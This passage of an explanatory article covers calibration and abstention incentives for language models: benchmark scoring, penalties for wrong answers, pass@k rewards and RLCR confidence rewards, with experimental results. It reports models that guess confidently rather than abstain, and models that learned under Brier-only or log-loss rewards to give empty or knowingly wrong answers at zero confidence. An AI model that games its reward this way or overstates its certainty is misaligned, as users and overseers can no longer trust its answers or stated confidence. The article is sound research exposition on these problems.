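| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

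The error fell by more than 40% in every row, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In the last row, the base model was also poorly calibrated, yet the corrected model did better than both the base model and the uncorrected model. The gains were smallest for Llama, whose base model gave many answers with low confidence and so provided less information.

A simpler method, from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), did better on Llama, with errors of 0.045 and 0.074. It adjusts a single temperature until the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's on questions where both choose the same answer. A different model can replace the tuned model's own base as the reference. With Google's small Gemma-3-12B in that role, the method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. *SupportCal* (2026) reports even lower errors in most of its tests by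 also using some questions on which the two models disagree.

Kong and colleagues' method takes more computation as the number of possible reports grows, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open ones. The corrected number is an estimate of how often answers of this kind are right. This is useful to a user, but it may not equal any of the tuned model's own probabilities.

### Credit if any of k attempts succeeds

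Developers can also change the reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that users often prompt a model several times and look for one good response, so training could reward the whole group of k attempts if at least one is correct.

If the model lists k different answers, its chance of success is the sum of their probabilities, so the best list contains the k most likely answers. In the example with beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best pair succeeds 80% of the time. If the k attempts are instead independent samples from one distribution, the expected reward is

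Σ p(y) (1 − (1 − π(y))ᵏ).

When k is greater than one, the expected reward is no longer linear in π(y). Raising an answer's probability helps less the higher it already is, because an attempt that repeats an earlier answer can't add to the reward. The expected reward is highest when its slope is the same for every answer the model uses, which makes 1 − π(y) proportional to p(y) raised to the power −1/(k − 1) among those answers.

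| Attempts k | First answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | 48% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

The best output for three attempts is close to the model's beliefs, but only by coincidence. With many attempts, the best output is almost uniform, so it reveals as little about those beliefs as always giving the top answer does.

A suitable mixture of pass@k rewards recovers the model's full set of probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on the logarithm of the probability of success. The gradient of this objective is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. When there is one correct answer, the logarithm of the probability of giving it is log loss with the sign reversed. A model that believes three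 answers are 50%, 30% and 20% likely to be correct therefore does best by giving them with those probabilities, as in next-word training.

In experiments, rewarding groups of attempts has improved coverage, but results differ on how much diversity remains. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this approach preserves diversity and helps models solve more problems, and *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models explored more varied outputs. But *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) found that diversity still declined during such training in tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

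In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, with a point for each correct one. They compared it with a model trained on single answers and sampled three times. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, the model trained on lists averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for the single-answer model, and used 43% fewer tokens. However, its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the most likely diagnosis first. On programming tasks, the model trained on lists did better on the first answer too, with 49% of its first programs correct, compared with 29%.

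Another option is to keep the reward for a single correct answer and add a second reward that makes answer frequencies informative again. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives correct samples extra credit for agreeing with the other samples for the same question, and incorrect samples extra credit for disagreeing with them. A model trained this way should repeat the same answer when it is right and give varying answers when it is wrong, so a user can judge its confidence by asking the same question several times.

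## Benchmarks, guessing and "I don't know"

Most benchmarks score a model the way the last section's training does, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the model's most likely answer has a probability of only 5%, giving it still scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Accuracy, like zero-one loss, therefore elicits the mode but not its probability.

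In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a score, whatever the model believes. They assume only that the list of possible responses is finite and that at least one of them would earn the point. Some response must then have an above-zero probability of earning the point, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining.

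### A penalty for wrong answers

Now give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. An answer that is correct with probability p earns on average

p − k(1 − p) = (k + 1)p − k.

This is above zero only if p > k/(k + 1). It also rises with p, so if the model answers at all, its best answer is still the most likely one.

| Penalty k | Answer only above | Expected score at p = 60% | At p = 78% | At p = 95% |
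|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.75 |

The score thus elicits the top answer and whether its probability clears the threshold. At k = 4, beliefs of 81% and 99% lead to the same report. When the model abstains, a reader learns only that no answer clears the threshold. In the repair example, the most likely duration, one week, has a probability of 40%, so at k = 1 the model should abstain, and the customer learns only that no single duration is more than 50% likely.

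An examiner can learn more by repeating the question with a different penalty. If a model maximizes its expected score, answers when the penalty is k = 3 and abstains when it is k = 4, it must give its top answer a probability between 75% and 80%. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores.

A reward for abstaining works the same way. If a correct answer scores a, a wrong answer scores −b and abstaining scores c, answering has the higher expected score when p > (b + c)/(a + b). With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.75, the threshold is 75%, the same as for k = 3.

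### False answers from true training text

An earlier section described a model that repeats false repair times because its training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues show that next-word training produces false answers even when every statement in the text is true.

Their result covers facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and only one way to write it. The training text contains N questions, each followed by its correct answer or by an abstention, and the test questions come from the same source. Let s be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

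s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if the responses the model considers likely have the same total probability in the model as in the source of the text. For s = 20% and 100 million training examples, the second and third terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18% of its responses wrong.

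The bound uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The model can't know the birthday of someone it has never read about. But if the training text usually gives a date after such a question, log loss pushes the model to give one too, and the date is nearly always wrong. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because that answer appears less often in the training text.

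The bound is uninformative for facts that the training text repeats. It fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, but it doesn't explain why they invent references to books and articles, since real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks may store such references badly. The bound also applies only to next-word training, after which developers can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to the way benchmarks score models.

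### Which benchmarks give credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, where language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 available under the grading instructions for a fair reply with factual errors.

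Some tests credit abstention, but most of them aren't on the headline leaderboards. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, but this doesn't penalize guessing either, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect on rankings with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice, once as written and once with an instruction to always answer.

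| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.1 per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models have to answer, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing rather than from knowing more. The instruction to answer made GPT-5-mini answer another 62% of the questions and raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra ones were correct. Few users would want such guesses, even though they raise accuracy.

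With a full point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −0.05 on the plain questions and o4-mini would score −0.56, so a program that always abstains would beat both.

### Stating the penalty in the question

If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model can't tell whether it should guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", questions that state how the examiner will score errors and abstentions. The same model can then guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when they are.

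In February 2026 they tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of the time, with and without this check. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
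|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy (first column) by up to 13 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. It raises the score in every other column, and it also raised scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9.

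The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised the unchecked scores of all four models, most of all for Grok 4 (from 0.02 to 0.22). The gains at a stated penalty of zero arise partly because Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers there, since abstaining makes no sense without a penalty.

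They also concede that ordinary benchmarks have an advantage, because real users rarely state a threshold either. A model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge how serious an error would be for someone who just asks a question.

### Rival explanations for guessing

The argument is that scoring sustains false answers because developers choose data, methods and finished models by benchmark results, and so tend to reject a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. This is plausible, and the first column of the table shows such a drop in accuracy. But nobody has developed the same model under two sets of benchmarks to see whether it guesses less under one of them.

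Guessing may have other causes. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers favours the top answer directly, as the last section showed, so better leaderboards would help only if developers also changed their training rewards. A model might also lack a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right, or fail to compare that estimate with the threshold. In either case, a better incentive in the prompt would achieve little. Several researchers have tested this by telling models the penalty for an error.

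### Models that know the penalty

In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school arithmetic, medical questions and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. According to Moon's review of this work, stated penalties only partly changed whether models abstained.

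The same review describes a result from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). GPT-4o was told to answer whenever its confidence exceeded 10%, but it abstained on 47% of the questions. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so the most likely option always had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained. The study also found that a model's confidence predicts when it abstains. The models seem to use their uncertainty to decide when to abstain, but they don't seem to apply the threshold in the prompt.

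In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the payoffs. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, so they could count the wrong answers the model had avoided by abstaining and the correct answers it had given without being forced to guess. The thresholds in this table follow from the formula above.

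| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only above | Wrong answers held back | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large had almost no effect. Changing the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but a smaller one than the theory predicts. In the last row, an abstention scores forty times as much as a correct answer, but the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given. Consistent with the theory, multiplying all three payoffs by the same number, which leaves the threshold unchanged, barely changed the model's behaviour.

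Other parts of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%. Telling Meta's Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no payoffs, reduced the share it answered to 0.2%.

Moon separated the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On 40% of the questions, one model version made decisions that no fixed belief can justify, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

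A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is taking the stakes into account. Moon also tested the models by giving them the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, in the format with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points.

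The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond in the right direction, and they are much larger than Moon's. Models may therefore get better at following a stated threshold as they become more capable. For now, telling a model about a penalty does not reliably produce the report that the penalty elicits.

A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance that the answer was correct, and kept only answers above the threshold. On average, a threshold of 50% kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct, and a threshold of 90% kept 4%, of which 89% were correct. The conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 75%,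 the result was worse than always abstaining.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also reward abstention during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the reward for abstaining varied between runs. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

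| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the theory exactly. One of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than the best guess, and neither model abstained. Abstention then rises with the reward for abstaining, as the theory predicts. At a reward of 0.3, 82% of the answers Qwen gave were correct, and its average reward was 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model with the "I don't know" option.

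Granite abstained on every question at the same setting and scored 0.3 per question, more than it would have scored by answering them all. A model that could identify the questions where its confidence was above 65%, and answered only those, would have scored higher still. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems, where Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that a model already produces, and Granite produced almost no abstentions to strengthen. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it solved 66% of the problems and got the other 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Because the replacements are random, such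 examples teach a model to abstain but not when to do so. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, that version abstained on 39% of the problems, solved only 35% and got 26% wrong. Its average reward was −0.11, compared with 0.32 for the version that never abstained.

Moon tried to train OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to follow any threshold stated in the prompt by answering only when its estimated chance of being correct exceeded that threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the trained model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended. In both versions, however, the learned caution depended on the prompt's wording. The sentence "Keep your reply to a few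 words" raised the two-threshold model's answer rate at a threshold of 75% from 1% to more than 93%, and the four-threshold model also went back to answering 93% of the questions.

### Current results on penalized tests

The best-known test of current models that penalizes wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. It asks factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is k = 1. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%.

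Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part, not the share of all its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that 12% of its responses were wrong, out of the 21% that were not correct, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

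The next table combines the October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
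| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |

These models compete on mostly the same benchmarks, yet some guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer and others on almost none. So accuracy-based scoring can't be the whole explanation, and a developer can train a leading model that usually abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

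Such improvements may be partly due to the tests themselves, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's headline index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, so guessing now lowers a prominent score.

With this combination, a model can lose points by learning more answers, because the hallucination rate is a ratio and not an average over questions. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions out of 100, similar to Claude Fable 5.2, gets 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0 points of its index score from the two components. If it then learns the answers to the nine questions on which it abstained, its accuracy rises to 88%, but all 12 of its remaining failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate rises to 100% and the contribution falls to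 8.8 points. The net score doesn't have this flaw, and would rise from 67 to 76.

Penalties can also change the ranking of commercial products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Google's had the highest accuracy, 96.8%, ahead of OpenAI's with 94.8% and that of CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' employer, with 86.6%. With a penalty of k = 4, OpenAI's came first with 0.86, followed by Google's with 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.77.

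Much of Google's deficit comes from a second rule. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and Do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer to those as an error, even a correct one. Without this rule, OpenAI's system would still lead at k = 4, by 0.87 to 0.85, but at k = 1 Google's would lead by 0.94 to 0.93. OpenAI's system abstains more often and makes fewer errors, so which is better depends on how bad an error is for the user.

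## Rewards for an answer with a confidence

A penalty for wrong answers shows only whether a model's top answer clears one threshold. A model that states a confidence with its answer can report how likely the answer is to be right, provided the reward makes the true figure the best one to state. Damani and colleagues trained models on such a reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

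c − (q − c)².

The model earns a point if its answer is correct and, either way, loses the Brier score of its confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as an earlier section showed, so the expected reward is

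p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the best answer is the most likely one. In the repair example, "one week, 40%" has an expected reward of 0.16 and "ten weeks, 30%" has 0.09. Raising the confidence in "one week" to 100% lowers its expected reward to −0.20.

RLCR thus elicits the mode together with its probability. No loss elicits that probability alone, but a loss can elicit the pair because the mode maximizes the expected score for correctness and its probability is that maximum. A loss can elicit the mean and variance together for a similar reason.

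The reward is also closely related to the penalized tests of the last section. An examiner could draw a secret threshold t after the model states its confidence q, and count the answer only if q is above t. A counted answer scores 1 if correct and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, the average scores are 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that every reward with RLCR's two incentives is a mixture of such tests, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

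### Why log loss fails in this role

The reward needs the point for correctness. Without it, the expected reward at the best confidence is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can easily give an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

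With log loss, the point for correctness is not enough. A correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best confidence is still p, but the expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is correct | RLCR | RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | Log loss instead of Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
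| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under log loss, an answer less than about 65% likely to be right earns a lower reward than an answer that is certain to be wrong but given with zero confidence. A model that is 60% sure of its answer therefore does better to give one it knows is wrong and report zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem for answers less than 50% likely to be right.

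To find the general condition, let λ be the reward for a correct answer and S(q, c) a proper loss on the confidence. When the model states q = p, a small change in q has no effect on the expected loss, so the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is simply

λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)).

A likelier answer is always at least as good as a less likely one if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is never more than λ. This means that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no reward for correctness is large enough. Any bounded loss meets the condition if λ is large enough, and so does log loss if the model is not allowed to state very low confidences. Tan and colleagues divided log loss by ln 202, or about 5.3, which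 satisfies the condition for confidences of at least 1/203.

Damani and colleagues showed the failure in a small game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one. Under the log-loss reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while a model trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. But the same reward did little harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

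Experiments by Tan and colleagues on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model help explain the difference. They used a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
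| Log loss instead of Brier | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the log-loss reward, the model lost about two thirds of its correct answers on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. On the original HotpotQA questions, with all the paragraphs in place, accuracy barely fell. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. The scaled-down log loss did no visible harm on any dataset.

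A reward can satisfy the condition and still train a model poorly. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On the easier of the difficult mathematics problems, training with it led to an accuracy of 33.1%, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for correctness alone. This is probably because a correct answer receives little more than a wrong one when the model's confidence is low. At a stated confidence of 10%, the difference is only 0.11, compared with 0.20 under RLCR, where it is always 2q, and 1 under a plain reward for correctness.

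### The original experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs that contained the necessary facts. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, where they asked the model for its confidence after training. They also took the confidence from the answer's token probabilities, or from a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last two columns of the table are averages over six datasets outside the training domain, such as trivia and mathematics.

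| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | 56.2% | **0.21** |

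RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On other datasets the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

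The confidences also help in choosing among several answers a model gives to the same question. On average across seven datasets, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

On mathematics, RLCR was about as accurate as the correctness reward (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and had a lower calibration error (0.10 compared with 0.26). The model's analyses were often generic, so Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it first on 500 solutions with analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up lowered the calibration error on mathematics to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for the correctness reward.

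Much of that loss came from a formatting error. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Which results replicate

Several groups have since compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics. Ma and colleagues covered mathematics and programming, and Puri and colleagues medical diagnosis and programming. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the correctness reward and the second for RLCR.

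| Experiment | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | OLMo-2-7B | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
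| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | Qwen3-8B | 32.0% → 26.7% | 0.39 → 0.23 |
| Puri and colleagues, diagnosis | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 55% | 0.34 → 0.02 |
| Puri and colleagues, MBPP (programming) | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 27% | 0.56 → 0.53 |

Calibration improves in every row, as it did originally, although the improvement on MBPP is negligible. Only the diagnosis experiment matches the original error of 0.03. Some experiments also replicate the finding that accuracy barely falls, but others lose up to seven points.

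In Ma and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell mostly on hard tests. The model trained with RLCR did slightly better on MATH-500 than the one trained with the correctness reward, and both solved about nine problems in ten. On the 2024 AIME, the RLCR model solved 32.8% of the problems and the other solved 40.0%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Being right at low confidence adds little reward, which may partly explain the losses. It can't fully explain them, because the distilled Llama model lost the most accuracy on problems it mostly got right.

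Ma and colleagues blame a conflict during training. If an overconfident model's more confident responses tend to be correct, making them more frequent raises accuracy but also raises the average confidence, which is already too high. This doesn't contradict the proof above, which describes the best final report, not how training reaches it. To fix this, they train the answer on correctness and the confidence on a separate reward. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their method had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

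Their confidence reward, though, is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses among eight attempts. This reward is not proper, because absolute error elicits a median. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, 70% of the attempts are correct, and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for a correct response and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best report is the median, 85%, rather than 70%.

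Lee and Lee's method distorts the report in the other direction. Their model reports a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They add two penalties to the RLCR reward: the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the reasoning confidence when it is wrong. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report in it is p/(1 + p(1 − p)). A model with a 50% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting 40%. The method still had lower calibration errors than RLCR for all three models. Models trained with RLCR often remain overconfident, so rewarding understatement can bring their reported confidence closer to their actual accuracy, even though it doesn't reward an honest report.

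Proper scores can also work without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score applied to the probabilities of its confidence tokens. The paper proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can be perfectly calibrated while stating the same probability every time, so *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but never uses it to decide between methods. AUROC is a better test of usefulness. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a constant confidence scores 0.5.

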